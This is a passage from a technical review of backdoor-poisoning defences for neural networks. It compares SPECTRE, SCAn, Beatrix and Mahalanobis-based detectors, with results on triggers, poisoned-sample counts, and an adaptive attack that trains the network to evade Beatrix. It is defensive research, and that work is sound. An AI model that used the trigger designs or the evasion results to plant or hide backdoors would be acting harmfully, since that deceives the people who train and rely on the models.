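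Hayase and colleagues also tried nine other pairs of classes, with one-pixel and three-pixel triggers, and got worse results. SPECTRE removed at least 118 of 125 poisoned images in every one-pixel attack. In the three-pixel attacks with 125 poisoned images, it removed more than 100 for four of the pairs and fewer than 50 for the other five. When the attacker relabelled dogs as cats, it removed only one, and the retrained network's backdoor worked 67% of the time. The defence could also fail when there were more poisoned images. When the attacker relabelled aeroplanes as trucks, SPECTRE removed 374 of 500 poisoned images, but the attack still succeeded 58% of the time.

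Hayase and colleagues suspect that in the failed cases the network merges clean and poisoned features before the layer they examine. If so, a better covariance estimate at that layer would not help. Similarity between the two classes does not fully explain these failures, because SPECTRE also removed none of the 125 images when deer were relabelled as automobiles.

### Filtering many times

Even a good filter lets some poisoned data through, and this matters more when training is continuous. *Towards a Defense Against Backdoor Attacks in Continual Federated Learning* (Wang, Hayase et al., 2022) tests a version of SPECTRE for federated learning, where many clients train a shared model on their own data and a server combines their updates without seeing the data. Each client reports the average features of its samples from the target class, and SPECTRE filters out suspicious clients in every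 round.

With 15% malicious clients, the backdoor eventually worked 99% of the time on handwritten characters and 76% of the time on CIFAR-10. All the other defences Wang and colleagues compared did about as badly or worse. They attribute this to "backdoor leakage", in which a little poison passes the filter each round and the model learns the backdoor over many rounds.

Small samples may have contributed. The server picked 50 clients per round, and Wang and colleagues set $k$ to 32, so the robust estimator had about 1.6 samples per dimension. They did not vary the number of clients per round, so the experiment cannot separate this effect from leakage.

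Their own remedy trains a second model only on the clients that pass the filter and stops early, before the model can learn the backdoor. When the main model assigns an input to the target class, the second model makes the final decision. This lowered the attack's success rate to 0.7% on handwritten characters and 1.4% on CIFAR-10. The filter is therefore still useful even if it doesn't remove all the poison, as long as it leaves little enough for early stopping to work.

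### Whether the whitening has to be robust

Whitening the samples with their ordinary covariance would be simpler, but it would remove the extra variance that a spectral method uses to detect poison. That covariance already includes the variance the poison adds in its own direction, so the whitened samples have a variance of exactly 1 in every direction.

The Mahalanobis distance suffers as well. If the poisoned samples are centred $\delta$ clean standard deviations from the clean mean and vary as much as clean ones, the squared distance of their centre from the overall mean is

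$$\frac{(1-\varepsilon)^2\delta^2}{1+\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\delta^2}\ <\ \frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}.$$

The limit on the right is the number of clean samples per poisoned one. With 5,000 clean images, the squared distance stays below 40 for 125 poisoned images and below 10 for 500, however far the attacker moves them. Because of this effect, which statisticians call masking, the squared distance at seven standard deviations is 21.5 with 125 poisoned images and 8.0 with 500, instead of 49.

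Wang and colleagues use a constructed example to argue that robust estimation is necessary. Clean features have the same large variance in every direction except one, where it is small, and all the poison sits at a single point along that direction. Without whitening, the direction of greatest variance is almost perpendicular to the poison. After ordinary whitening, all directions are equivalent, so the method in effect picks one at random. In high dimensions, a random direction is also almost perpendicular to the poison. In both cases the filter removes clean samples, which raises the share of poison.

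The example shows that these methods can fail when the score uses only the top direction ($\alpha=\infty$). With a smaller $\alpha$, the score still includes some of the ordinary distance. Hayase and colleagues tested the alternatives on real features with $\alpha=4$. The table gives the number of poisoned images removed.

| Attack | Poisoned images | No whitening | Ordinary covariance | Robust covariance |
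|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel | 500 | 471 | 471 | 500 |
| One pixel | 125 | 0 | 51 | 124 |
| Three pixels | 250 | 0 | 119 | 245 |
| One wave | 250 | 2 | 105 | 248 |
| Two waves | 125 | 0 | 0 | 124 |
| Correct labels, small distortions | 125 | 1 | 125 | 125 |
| Correct labels, generated images | 125 | 79 | 124 | 125 |

Robust whitening was never worse than ordinary whitening and was often far better. But ordinary whitening was nearly perfect against the attacks with correct labels, and it removed 94% of the poison in the largest one-pixel attack. If masking were the only factor, ordinary whitening would do worse as the amount of poison grows, but in the one-pixel attacks it did better. The automatic choice of $k$ may be the reason. A squared distance of 8 stands out in 5 dimensions, where clean squared distances have a standard deviation of about 3, but not in 50 dimensions, where the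 standard deviation is 10.

Wang and colleagues also prove that the robust version works when the clean and poisoned means are far enough apart in Mahalanobis distance, so a large clean variance in an unrelated direction no longer matters. The required distance grows only with $\sqrt{\log(1/\varepsilon)}$ as the poison becomes rarer, compared with $1/\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ for spectral signatures. The theorem assumes that clean and poisoned features are both Gaussian and that the poisoned ones vary less than the clean ones in every direction. It also needs on the order of $d^2/\varepsilon^3$ samples, up to logarithmic factors.

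### Breakdown points

Statisticians often measure robustness by the breakdown point, the smallest share of samples that an attacker must replace to move an estimate arbitrarily far. For the ordinary mean and covariance of $n$ samples, it is $1/n$, because one sample is enough if it is sufficiently extreme. For a covariance matrix, breakdown can also mean that the smallest eigenvalue falls to zero.

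The minimum covariance determinant (MCD) is a classic estimator with a high breakdown point. It computes the mean and covariance from only the $h$ samples whose covariance matrix has the smallest determinant, meaning those that form the most compact cloud. Checking every subset is impractical for all but tiny datasets, so the usual algorithm starts from several initial subsets and repeatedly replaces each with the $h$ samples closest to its mean in Mahalanobis distance.

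Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Detection Framework for AI-Related Content and Artifacts*, apply the MCD to network features. They say that $h=\lfloor(n+d+1)/2\rfloor$ gives the highest breakdown point and that $h=0.75n$ is common when contamination is mild. For their version, which estimates several classes together, they prove a breakdown point of at least $(n-h+1)/n$ when the classes are of equal size. With 1,000 samples per class and $h=750$, an attacker would have to replace at least 25.1% of a class to break the estimate.

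A high breakdown point guarantees only that the estimate stays bounded, so poison at a moderate distance can still distort it. In 512 dimensions, a displacement of seven standard deviations adds 49 to a squared distance whose standard deviation among clean samples is 32. Many clean samples lie further out than the average poisoned one, so the MCD would discard them first. In 20 dimensions, the standard deviation is only 6.3, so the poison stands out clearly if the projection has kept its displacement.

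Zhang and colleagues also use random projections to reduce the dimension before estimating the covariance. With features from the language model RoBERTa, their detector distinguished text by GPT-5.4 from human writing with an AUC of 96.9%. This supports using Mahalanobis distances on such features, but the comparison did not include the same detector with an ordinary covariance estimate, so it is unclear how much robust estimation helped.

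### Why 30 samples are not enough

The MCD needs more than $d$ samples in its subset, because otherwise every subset's covariance matrix has a determinant of zero and the MCD cannot choose between them. With 512 features and 30 samples, the formula for the highest breakdown point gives a subset of 271 samples, about nine times as many as the defender has.

A regularised MCD avoids the zero determinants by shrinking each subset's covariance before comparing determinants. Zhang and colleagues similarly require the smallest eigenvalue to stay above a fixed limit. Both methods make the calculation possible, but neither adds information about the directions that the subset does not cover. Choosing a subset also reduces the sample size. With $h=22$ out of 30, a defender who wants ten samples per feature can keep only two features.

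The theoretical guarantee for SPECTRE's estimator requires even more data. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, it needs $d^2/\varepsilon^2$ samples, which is about 7 billion for 4,096 features and 5% contamination. Even at $k=20$ and 10% contamination, the requirement is 40,000, about eight times the size of a CIFAR-10 class. The evidence that SPECTRE works with fewer samples is therefore experimental. The guarantee covers the worst possible poison, whereas the attackers in those experiments did not design theirs to mislead the covariance estimator.

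The dependence on $d^2$ comes partly from the need for a fast algorithm. Hayase and colleagues cite a method that needs only order $d$ samples, but its running time grows exponentially with the dimension. They also cite evidence that even $d^{1.99}$ samples are probably too few for any fast algorithm. An ordinary covariance estimate reaches a fixed accuracy in every direction with order $d$ samples, so protecting against worst-case poison with a fast algorithm takes many more samples, and a defender with a small clean set is already short of them.

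### Combining trusted and untrusted data

Robust estimators assume that most samples are clean, which may not be true in a poisoned class. The traffic-sign example for SCAn had 800 attack images and 900 clean ones. With 1,000 attack images, a robust estimator could fit the attack images and treat the clean ones as outliers.

*Learning from Untrusted Data* (Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant, 2017) studies estimation when most samples may be bad. No method can then identify the right answer from the data alone, because the bad samples could look like a clean population. A method can still produce a short list of candidate answers, at least one of which is accurate, and we can use a few trusted samples to choose the right one. The paper calls learning with these trusted samples semi-verified learning.

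Choosing between candidates takes far fewer samples than estimating a covariance. If a class contains two Gaussian groups whose centres are seven standard deviations apart, and both centres are estimated accurately from the untrusted data, a single trusted image is almost always enough to identify the clean group. The image lies closer to the wrong centre only if it deviates by more than 3.5 standard deviations in that direction, which happens about once in 4,300 cases.

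A trusted set can also be used to check a direction that a method such as SPECTRE flags as suspicious. Suppose the whole class has a variance of 2.17 in that direction, but the clean samples have a variance of 1. If the clean samples are Gaussian, 30 trusted images would show a variance as high as 2.17 less than once in 1,000 cases. This holds for any number of features, because the direction comes from the untrusted data and the trusted images are used only to estimate one variance.

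The check is less reliable when the clean data contain a rare but legitimate group, such as an unusual breed of dog. If that group makes up 2.4% of the class, the same share as 125 poisoned images, it will be missing from a set of 30 trusted images 48% of the time, and the defender could then mistake it for poison. With 300 trusted images from the class, the group would be missing less than 0.1% of the time.

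## The case for replacing the joint Gaussian with medians of single features

Thirty clean images are far too few to estimate the covariance matrix of 512 features, but enough to roughly estimate the typical value and spread of any one feature. Ma and colleagues, who built the backdoor detector Beatrix, argue that a multivariate Gaussian is unreliable in high dimensions when clean data are scarce, so a defender should not fit one. Beatrix instead compares each feature with its median across the clean images and adds up the large deviations.

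Scoring features one at a time normally loses their correlations, which is why the diagonal estimator could not distinguish point A from point B in the two-feature example. Beatrix is designed to keep these correlations by multiplying features together within each image and then scoring the products.

### Gram matrices of one image

A convolutional layer applies each of its $d$ filters, called channels, at $m$ positions in the image. The output for one image is a table $V$ with a row for every channel and a column for every position. Many networks then average each row, which leaves a feature vector of $d$ numbers. Beatrix instead computes the Gram matrix

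$$G=VV^\top,\qquad G_{ij}=\sum_{k=1}^{m}V_{ik}V_{jk}.$$

An entry is large when its two channels are active at the same positions. For example, if both channels have activations of 2 and 0 at two positions, their entry is 4. If one has 2 and 0 and the other has 0 and 2, the entry is 0, even though each channel still averages 1.

Each entry of the Gram matrix, divided by $m$, is the second moment of two channels across the positions of one image, which equals their covariance plus the product of their means. A single image is therefore enough to compute the Gram matrix exactly, whereas the covariance matrix of a Gaussian feature model describes how features vary together from image to image and so takes many images to estimate.

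Beatrix also uses higher orders of the Gram matrix,

$$G^{(p)}_{ij}=\left(\sum_{k=1}^{m}V_{ik}^{\,p}\,V_{jk}^{\,p}\right)^{1/p},$$

which give more weight to positions where both channels are strongly active. Two channels with an activation of 1 at each of four positions have an entry of 4 at order 1 and 1.41 at order 4. Two channels with an activation of 2 at one position and 0 elsewhere have an entry of 4 at both orders. Ma and colleagues found that the false-positive rate stopped improving at about four orders, so they used orders 1 to 4 in most experiments.

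With 512 channels, each order has 131,328 distinct entries, so four orders give 525,312 values per image. A joint Gaussian over these values would have about 138 billion distinct covariance entries. Beatrix needs only a median and a measure of spread for each value.

Ma and colleagues also give a theoretical reason for using Gram matrices. If the feature vectors $z$ of a group of images have mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$, the expected Gram matrix $zz^\top$ is $\mu\mu^\top+\Sigma$. Clean and poisoned images with the same mean but different covariances therefore have different average Gram matrices, but SCAn could not distinguish them because it compares group means. This result is about averages over many images, however, and a single poisoned image stands out only if its Gram entries differ from the clean average by more than those of clean images usually do.

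### The score

For each class, Beatrix computes the median $\tilde s_j$ and the median absolute deviation $\text{MAD}_j$ of every value $j$ over the clean images. It then sets a band from $l_j=\tilde s_j-10\,\text{MAD}_j$ to $u_j=\tilde s_j+10\,\text{MAD}_j$. A new image that the network assigns to the class gets a deviation for each of its values:

$$\delta_j=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } l_j\le s_j\le u_j,\\ (l_j-s_j)/l_j & \text{if } s_j<l_j,\\ (s_j-u_j)/u_j & \text{if } s_j>u_j.\end{cases}$$

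For a median of 20 and a MAD of 1, the band runs from 10 to 30, and a value of 45 has a deviation of 0.5. The score is the average of all 525,312 deviations. Beatrix flags the image if the score exceeds a threshold based on clean images left out of the fit.

The band is so wide that Beatrix can only detect triggers that change some values drastically. For Gaussian data the MAD is 0.67 standard deviations, so the band extends 6.7 standard deviations to each side, and a clean value would fall outside it about once in 65 billion cases. If every value were Gaussian and the medians and MADs were exact, nearly all clean images would score exactly 0. A poisoned image in which every value had shifted by three standard deviations would also score 0, although a Mahalanobis distance with an accurate covariance would easily detect that change.

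In the two-feature example, the product of the features is 1 for point A and −1 for point B. Fewer than one in 100,000 clean inputs have a product of −1 or less, so a score based on the product can recover the information that the diagonal estimator loses. But the median and the MAD of the product are both about 0.39, so a band of ten MADs either side of the median runs from roughly −3.5 to 4.2, and Beatrix would accept B.

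The lower half of the band often has no effect. Many layers output no negative activations, so their Gram entries can't be negative either. When the MAD is more than a tenth of the median, the lower edge is below zero and no entry can fall below it. The score then increases only with unusually strong activity.

Ma and colleagues score the values separately because, they say, the Gram matrix already accounts for correlations between features. It does so only partly, because its entries are themselves correlated across images. If an image activates every channel 1.5 times as strongly as usual, every entry of every order grows by a factor of 2.25. Beatrix treats this single change as 525,312 separate ones, whereas a covariance matrix could show that clean images often differ in this way. In the closest test of this problem, Ma and colleagues randomly changed the brightness, contrast, saturation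 and hue of the clean images. The infected class still stood out even when they altered all 30 images.

### How precise and how robust the MAD is

The MAD estimates the spread of Gaussian data less precisely than the standard deviation does. For $n$ samples, the estimated standard deviation has a variance of about $0.5\,\sigma^2/n$. The MAD, multiplied by 1.4826 to put it on the same scale, has a variance of about $1.36\,\sigma^2/n$, so its efficiency is 37%. With 30 clean images, the standard error is about 21% of $\sigma$ for the MAD and 13% for the standard deviation. The MAD is then only as precise as a standard deviation estimated from 11 images.

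This objection to Beatrix is weak. Even if the estimated MAD is half its true value, the band still extends 3.4 standard deviations to each side. The MAD also loses less efficiency when the data have heavier tails than a Gaussian, as sums of products such as Gram entries probably do. Its efficiency relative to the sample standard deviation is about 60% for a Laplace distribution, and for a t distribution with five degrees of freedom the MAD is the more precise estimator.

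The median absolute deviation (MAD) has a breakdown point of 50%, the highest possible. An attacker would have to replace half of the clean images, 15 out of 30, to make it arbitrarily large, while a single image can do the same to the standard deviation. Unlike the minimum covariance determinant, the MAD needs only a handful of samples, because it measures the spread of one feature at a time. Ma and colleagues report that Beatrix still worked with up to five poisoned images among the 30.

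The MAD can also fall to zero without an attack. If more than half of the clean images never activate two channels together, the median and the MAD of that pair's entry are both 0. The deviation formula then divides by zero, so an implementation has to add a small constant.

### Finding the infected class

Beatrix can also identify which class an attacker has targeted, given many images that the network has assigned to each class. It uses the scores to divide each class into suspicious and ordinary images, then tests whether the two groups come from the same distribution.

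The test is based on the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). This measure uses a kernel, a function $k$ that gives the similarity of two feature vectors, such as $k(x,x')=\exp(-\beta\|x-x'\|^2)$. If $x$ and $x'$ come from one group and $y$ and $y'$ from the other, then

$$\text{MMD}^2=\mathbb{E}\,k(x,x')+\mathbb{E}\,k(y,y')-2\,\mathbb{E}\,k(x,y).$$

The result is zero when images are as similar across groups as within them. With the ordinary inner product as the kernel, the result is the squared distance between the group means. With the exponential kernel, the result also depends on differences in spread and shape, so the test doesn't need to assume that the features are Gaussian or that the groups share a covariance. Beatrix subtracts a fraction of each of the first two terms as regularisation, which makes the test work better when the groups are small or unequal in size.

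Beatrix then compares the classes with each other using the same anomaly index and threshold as SCAn.

### Results with few clean images

Ma and colleagues gave Beatrix 30 clean images per class and tested it on Nguyen and Tran's input-aware attack, which uses dynamic triggers. They trained one infected network for each target class, 43 for GTSRB and 10 for CIFAR-10. For comparison, they trained networks with fixed triggers, 172 for GTSRB and 40 for CIFAR-10. The table gives F1 scores in percent. F1 is the harmonic mean of recall (the share of infected cases found) and precision (the share of flagged cases that are infected).

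| Trigger | Task | Dataset | SCAn | Beatrix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Find infected classes | GTSRB | 96.2 | 96.8 |
| Fixed | Find infected classes | CIFAR-10 | 91.4 | 92.7 |
| Fixed | Flag single inputs | GTSRB | 91.4 | 98.1 |
| Fixed | Flag single inputs | CIFAR-10 | 93.5 | 97.2 |
| Dynamic | Find infected classes | GTSRB | 36.9 | 91.1 |
| Dynamic | Find infected classes | CIFAR-10 | 47.1 | 90.9 |
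| Dynamic | Flag single inputs | GTSRB | 75.3 | 99.8 |
| Dynamic | Flag single inputs | CIFAR-10 | 33.0 | 97.2 |

With dynamic triggers on GTSRB, Beatrix found 41 of the 43 infected classes and SCAn found 19. Beatrix could identify the infected class with only eight clean images, although identifying a class is easier than flagging single inputs.

Beatrix also takes only about 35 microseconds to score an image after the network has processed it, compared with more than 13 seconds for SCAn.

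Beatrix did less well on text. It detected 75.2% of poisoned texts at a false-positive rate of 5% when the trigger was a sentence that a language model had written to follow each input.

### Gram features or medians

The results with fixed triggers suggest that avoiding the covariance is not the main reason for Beatrix's advantage. A covariance estimated from clean images should be about equally poor whatever trigger the attacker uses. If the poor estimate were SCAn's main problem, SCAn should also have struggled to find classes infected with fixed triggers, but it did almost as well as Beatrix, finding 165 of the 172 infected classes on GTSRB while Beatrix found 168. In a two-dimensional projection by Ma and colleagues, the features of clean images and images with dynamic triggers overlap while their Gram features separate, which also suggests that the advantage comes mainly from the Gram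 features.

An attack designed to defeat Beatrix gives more evidence that the signal is in the Gram features. Ma and colleagues let the attacker control training and penalise differences between the Gram matrices of poisoned and clean images. On CIFAR-10, with a weak penalty, Beatrix detected 87.2% of poisoned inputs at a false-positive rate of 1%. A penalty ten times as strong reduced this to 51.7%, while the network's accuracy on clean images fell only from 92.7% to 89.8%. Doubling that penalty reduced detection to 14.0%, but also reduced accuracy to 69.5%.

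In an ablation study, Ma and colleagues also tested a version of Beatrix that uses the mean and variance of each value instead of the median and MAD. The F1 for flagging single inputs with dynamic triggers fell from 99.8% to 96.6% on GTSRB and from 97.2% to 86.0% on CIFAR-10. However, their formula for this version has the variance where a standard deviation belongs, which would make the width of the band depend on the scale of the features. Even with that corrected, a band of ten standard deviations would be about 1.5 times as wide as one of ten MADs. The drop in F1 may therefore come from the width of the band rather than the loss of the MAD's robustness.

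In another version, replacing the kernel test with a Mahalanobis distance lowered the F1 for finding infected classes from 91.1% to 75.0% on GTSRB and from 90.9% to 15.4% on CIFAR-10, where it found only one of the ten infected classes. This is the most direct evidence for avoiding the covariance, but Ma and colleagues do not report how they estimated the covariance or whether they regularised it. On GTSRB, this version still had about twice SCAn's F1 of 36.9%, which suggests that the Gram scores help even when the final decision uses a Mahalanobis distance, but on CIFAR-10 it did worse than SCAn.

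Both versions keep the Gram features, so the ablation can't separate the two explanations. Separating them would require two more detectors, one that applies medians and MADs to the ordinary 512 features and one that fits a regularised covariance to the Gram features, perhaps after reducing their number.

### Later comparisons

Three other groups have since compared Beatrix and SCAn, and none of them reproduced Beatrix's clear lead on dynamic triggers. All three used the detectors to find poisoned images in a training set:

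- Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Activation Gradient based Poisoned Sample Detection Against Backdoor Attacks*, used 10 clean images per class.
- Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SCR*, used 30.
- Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reliable Poisoned Sample Detection against Backdoor Attacks Enhanced by Sharpness Aware Minimization*, used 250.

The table shows the share of poisoned CIFAR-10 images that each detector found for two attacks, SSBA and WaNet, which change every image differently. SSBA adds faint noise that a neural network generates for each image, and WaNet slightly warps the image.

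| Comparison | Clean images per class | Poisoned share | SSBA: SCAn | SSBA: Beatrix | WaNet: SCAn | WaNet: Beatrix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues | 10 | 10% | 97.3% | 10.3% | 87.4% | 0.9% |
| Yang and colleagues | 30 | 5% | 95.9% | 87.9% | 90.0% | 58.4% |
| Zhang, Zhu and colleagues | 250 | 5% | 93.9% | 16.8% | 66.3% | 1.2% |

Yuan and colleagues also tested the input-aware attack, on which Ma and colleagues had based their main results. On CIFAR-10, SCAn found 99.2% of the poisoned images and Beatrix found 0.4%. Beatrix also wrongly flagged 10.9% of the clean images, about 4,900, roughly the size of one class. It may have flagged a whole clean class, or the clean half of the infected class instead of the poisoned half. In either case, Beatrix would have chosen the wrong group, which would not show that the Gram features contain no signal. On Tiny ImageNet, a set of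 small photographs in 200 classes, Beatrix found 65.0% of the images with input-aware triggers and SCAn found 99.7%.

Beatrix did much worse with 250 clean images per class than with 30, so a shortage of clean images does not explain its low scores. Differences in how the three groups trained the networks or implemented Beatrix probably matter more.

In these comparisons, SCAn did poorly when little of the training set was poisoned. In Yuan and colleagues' tests, it identified the target class less than 20% of the time when 1% of the training set was poisoned. Many of the attacks in Yang and colleagues' tests poisoned about the same share, and SCAn missed the infected class in seven of 12 attacks on CIFAR-10. Averaged over all 12, Beatrix found 81.2% of the poisoned images and SCAn found 40.0%. Beatrix also did better on one attack with dynamic triggers, which changes a visual attribute of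 each image and keeps the correct label. Beatrix found 89.6% of these images on CIFAR-10 and 94.0% on CIFAR-100, while SCAn missed the infected class on both datasets.

On datasets with more classes, the averages reversed. SCAn found 65.9% of the poisoned images on CIFAR-100 and 65.7% on Tiny ImageNet, while Beatrix found 37.4% and 53.7%. Pooling could explain this. With 30 clean images per class, SCAn estimates its covariance from 300 images on CIFAR-10, 3,000 on CIFAR-100 and 6,000 on Tiny ImageNet, but Beatrix always computes its medians from 30. However, the poison is also more concentrated when classes are smaller. Poisoning 1% of the training set adds 500 images to the target class, which has 5,000 clean images in CIFAR-10 and 500 in CIFAR-100.

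Zhang, Zhu and colleagues improved Beatrix by adding back a covariance. They estimated it from the clean images and from training images that looked clean, then used it to whiten the features before running Beatrix. Detection rose from 56.6% to 67.0% when the trigger was a small patch and from 5.0% to 27.1% when it was a pattern blended into the whole image, with the false-positive rate unchanged at 5%. They had 2,500 trusted images in total, so the result does not show that whitening would help a defender with 30.

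### Other ways to avoid the covariance

Some newer detectors work with very few clean images and do not estimate the covariance of the features. Yang and colleagues' detector takes the features of each suspect image and subtracts the closest weighted average of the features of clean images in its class. It then looks for a shift that many of the remainders in a class share, and scores each image along the direction of that shift. With 30 clean images per class, it found more than 99.5% of the poisoned images on average on each of three datasets and flagged less than 2% of the clean ones.

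The weighted average removes variation that the suspect image shares with the clean ones, so it uses information about how features vary together, much as a covariance would. Its success therefore does not support scoring features one at a time. When Yang and colleagues subtracted the plain class average instead, detection fell to 90.5% on CIFAR-10, 77.5% on CIFAR-100 and 44.4% on Tiny ImageNet.

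*TED++* (Le, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses distances to individual clean images. In each layer, the detector finds the nearest clean image of the predicted class and converts its distance into a rank, assigning the worst possible rank if the distance is larger than normal among clean images. It then applies principal component analysis to the list of ranks, one per layer, and flags lists that don't fit the clean pattern. Le and colleagues report near-perfect detection with five clean images per class. The method still relies on correlations, but between a few layers instead of hundreds of features, so it needs far fewer clean images.

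## Whether too few samples or non-Gaussian features cause more error

Ma and colleagues give two reasons for not fitting a multivariate Gaussian to network features: a defender has too few clean images to estimate it, and the features may not be Gaussian. More samples, shrinkage or pooling can make the estimated covariance more accurate, but if the features are far from Gaussian, a detector may perform badly even with the exact covariance.

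For log-likelihood, the two errors add up exactly. Let $p$ be the true distribution of the features, $g$ the Gaussian with the same mean and covariance as $p$, and $\hat g$ the Gaussian fitted to $n$ samples. Then

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,\hat g)=\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,g)+\mathrm{KL}(g\,\|\,\hat g).$$

The equation holds because the logarithm of a Gaussian density is quadratic in the features, so its average depends only on the mean and covariance, which $p$ and $g$ share. The first term is the model error, which does not depend on $n$. The second is the estimation error, which falls towards zero as $n$ grows.

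Detection rates can't be divided exactly into estimation error and model error, but when the Gaussian is fitted to a very large sample, almost all the error is model error. With a million images and 1024 features, estimation error reduces an anomaly's displacement, relative to the spread of clean scores, by only about 0.05%. Müller and Hein had samples of this size, so their results are the best evidence of how much error the Gaussian model itself causes.

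### Feature vectors of very different lengths

Müller and Hein trace the uneven performance of the Mahalanobis distance to its two assumptions, that the features of each class are Gaussian and that all classes have the same covariance. One check on the first assumption uses the norm, or length, of the feature vectors. If $z$ is Gaussian with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$, then

$$\mathbb{E}\|z\|^2=\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma)+\|\mu\|^2,\qquad \operatorname{Var}\|z\|^2=2\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma^2)+4\mu^\top\Sigma\mu .$$

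Gaussian vectors in high dimensions all have nearly the same norm, as long as many directions contribute to the variance. For 1024 independent Gaussian features with mean 0 and variance 1, the squared norm averages 1024 with a standard deviation of 45, so the norm is about 32, give or take 2%. If the variances instead decline as 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, the norm varies by about 12%.

To see how much the norms would vary if the features were Gaussian, Müller and Hein drew artificial features from the Gaussians they had fitted to SwinV2-B. The real norms varied much more than the artificial ones, both between and within classes, and had heavy tails. The features of SwinV2-B and DeiT3-B, another vision transformer, also had much heavier tails than a Gaussian along single directions. By contrast, the features of ViT-B, a transformer trained with the augreg recipe of data augmentation and regularisation,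 were close to Gaussian.

A simple model shows why variable lengths hurt detection. Suppose each clean image's deviation from its class mean is a Gaussian vector multiplied by a random factor with mean 1 and standard deviation $s$. The spread of the squared distances, relative to their average, is then roughly

$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{d}+4s^2}.$$

With 1024 features and $s=0.1$, the squared distances of clean images have a standard deviation of about 210, compared with 45 when $s=0$. An anomaly seven standard deviations from the mean adds only 49 to its squared distance. The corresponding formula for a covariance estimated from $n$ Gaussian samples has $2/(n-d)$ in place of $4s^2$, so the two formulas give the same spread when $n-d=1/(2s^2)$. A 10% variation in scale therefore spreads the scores as much as fitting the covariance to only 50 more samples than there are features.

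In SwinV2-B, images with long feature vectors got large distances whether they were foreign or not. Müller and Hein found that the detector caught more foreign images when they lengthened the images' feature vectors and fewer when they shortened them. Many foreign images had short vectors and so passed as normal. Plain black or single-colour images can pass for the same reason. The detector missed at least 10% of the images for ten of 17 kinds of artificial image that should be easy to detect.

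### Classes that vary by different amounts

To check the assumption of a shared covariance, Müller and Hein compare each class's covariance $\hat\Sigma_c$ with the pooled covariance $\hat\Sigma$. The matrix of relative differences is

$$A_c=\hat\Sigma^{-1/2}(\hat\Sigma_c-\hat\Sigma)\hat\Sigma^{-1/2}.$$

For a unit vector $u$, the number $u^\top A_cu$ is the relative difference between the class's variance and the pooled variance in one direction of the whitened features. The deviation score is its average square over random directions,

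$$\mathbb{E}_u\!\left[(u^\top A_cu)^2\right]=\frac{2\operatorname{tr}(A_c^2)+\operatorname{tr}(A_c)^2}{d(d+2)},$$

averaged again over all classes. SwinV2-B scored 0.26, which corresponds to a typical difference of 51%, since $\sqrt{0.26}\approx0.51$. ViT-B scored 0.05, or 22%.

Sampling error contributes little to these scores. For Gaussian data it adds about $2/n_c$, where $n_c$ is the number of images in the class, and ImageNet's classes have more than 1,000 images on average. The same formula can be used to express the error from pooling as a number of images. In a random direction, a variance estimated from nine images of the class itself would be about as accurate as SwinV2-B's pooled variance. Matching ViT-B's pooled variance would take about 40 images.

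The score mostly reflects differences in overall spread and barely changes with differences in shape. If a class has twice the pooled variance in half of 1024 directions and no variance in the rest, the differences cancel in $\operatorname{tr}(A_c)$ and the score is only 0.002. A score of 0.26 therefore suggests that some classes vary more than average in most directions and others vary less.

### Scaling features to unit length

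Müller and Hein's remedy, Mahalanobis++, divides every feature vector by its norm before estimating the means and covariance, and does the same to each new input. The resulting vectors can't be exactly Gaussian, because they all have the same length. But along single directions their distribution moved closer to a Gaussian, and in SwinV2-B and DeiT3-B the class variances became more alike. The table shows the change in the deviation score and in the share of foreign images missed when the threshold accepts 95% of normal images. The foreign images come from NINCO, a test set whose makers removed images belonging to ImageNet's classes.

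| Model | Deviation score, original features | Deviation score, unit length | Missed, original features | Missed, unit length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SwinV2-B | 0.26 | 0.12 | 58.2% | 31.3% |
| DeiT3-B | 0.24 | 0.15 | 52.5% | 38.8% |
| ViT-B (augreg) | 0.05 | 0.05 | 31.3% | 35.7% |

Across 44 ImageNet models and five sets of foreign images, the average miss rate fell from 42.5% to 34.9%. On NINCO alone, it fell from 53.8% to 42.9%. The method helped 41 of the models, in one case reducing the miss rate from 95.5% to 44.5%. It raised the miss rate of the other three by two to three percentage points. Two of those three were augreg transformers, whose feature norms were already well behaved. SwinV2-B's detector passed all 17 tests with artificial images.

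Scaling the features to unit length also spread false alarms more evenly across classes. At the same threshold, SwinV2-B's detector rejected normal images from 634 of the 1,000 classes with the original features and from 728 with the unit-length ones. If every image were equally likely to be rejected, the number would be about 900, because chance would leave some classes out. Scaling therefore removes only part of the difference between classes.

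These results are strong evidence that model error can be large even with a million samples, but weaker evidence that the features need to be Gaussian. Scaling removes the vector's length, which was causing detection errors, and that could help even if the rest of the distribution isn't Gaussian.

### What a failed normality test means

Ma and colleagues tested features one at a time with the Shapiro–Wilk test, which sorts the sample values and compares them with the values expected from a sorted Gaussian sample. At the 5% significance level, the test rejected normality for about 60% of the features. If all the features were Gaussian, it would reject about 5%, so many clearly are not Gaussian.

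The test detects smaller deviations as the sample grows, so the share of rejections does not measure how far the features deviate from a Gaussian. For example, a Student's t distribution with ten degrees of freedom has only slightly heavier tails than a Gaussian. A sample of 30 values from it would usually pass the test, while a sample of 5,000 would almost always fail.

The Mahalanobis distance can rank inputs well even when the features fail a normality test. In a multivariate t distribution, for example, every feature would fail the test with enough data. But the density falls steadily as the Mahalanobis distance grows, so the distance still orders inputs from most to least typical.

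Passing the test would not guarantee good detection either. Suppose one feature is a standard Gaussian and a second is equal to the first or to its negative, with equal probability. Both features would pass and are uncorrelated, but every clean point lies on one of two diagonal lines. The point (1.4, 0) can't occur in clean data, yet its squared distance is 1.96, close to the clean average of 2.

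Ma and colleagues use the test to argue against backdoor detectors that model both clean and attack images as Gaussian. They think Gaussian models work well for OOD detection, but Müller and Hein found that even there the fit is poor for many networks. Müller and Hein's evidence is also more useful for judging detectors, because they measured how detection changed when the fit improved.

### How many points each error costs

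Sample size alone can matter a lot. Estimating the covariance from 60 sentences instead of 30,000 lowered the AUC of Talur and colleagues' detector by 14 points. *MahaVar* (Kim and Yoon, 2026) reports AUCs with and without unit-length scaling, which give a rough idea of how much error in the Gaussian model lowers AUC when samples are plentiful.

| Network | Normal data | AUC, original features | AUC, unit length | Gain in points |
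|---|---|---|---|---|
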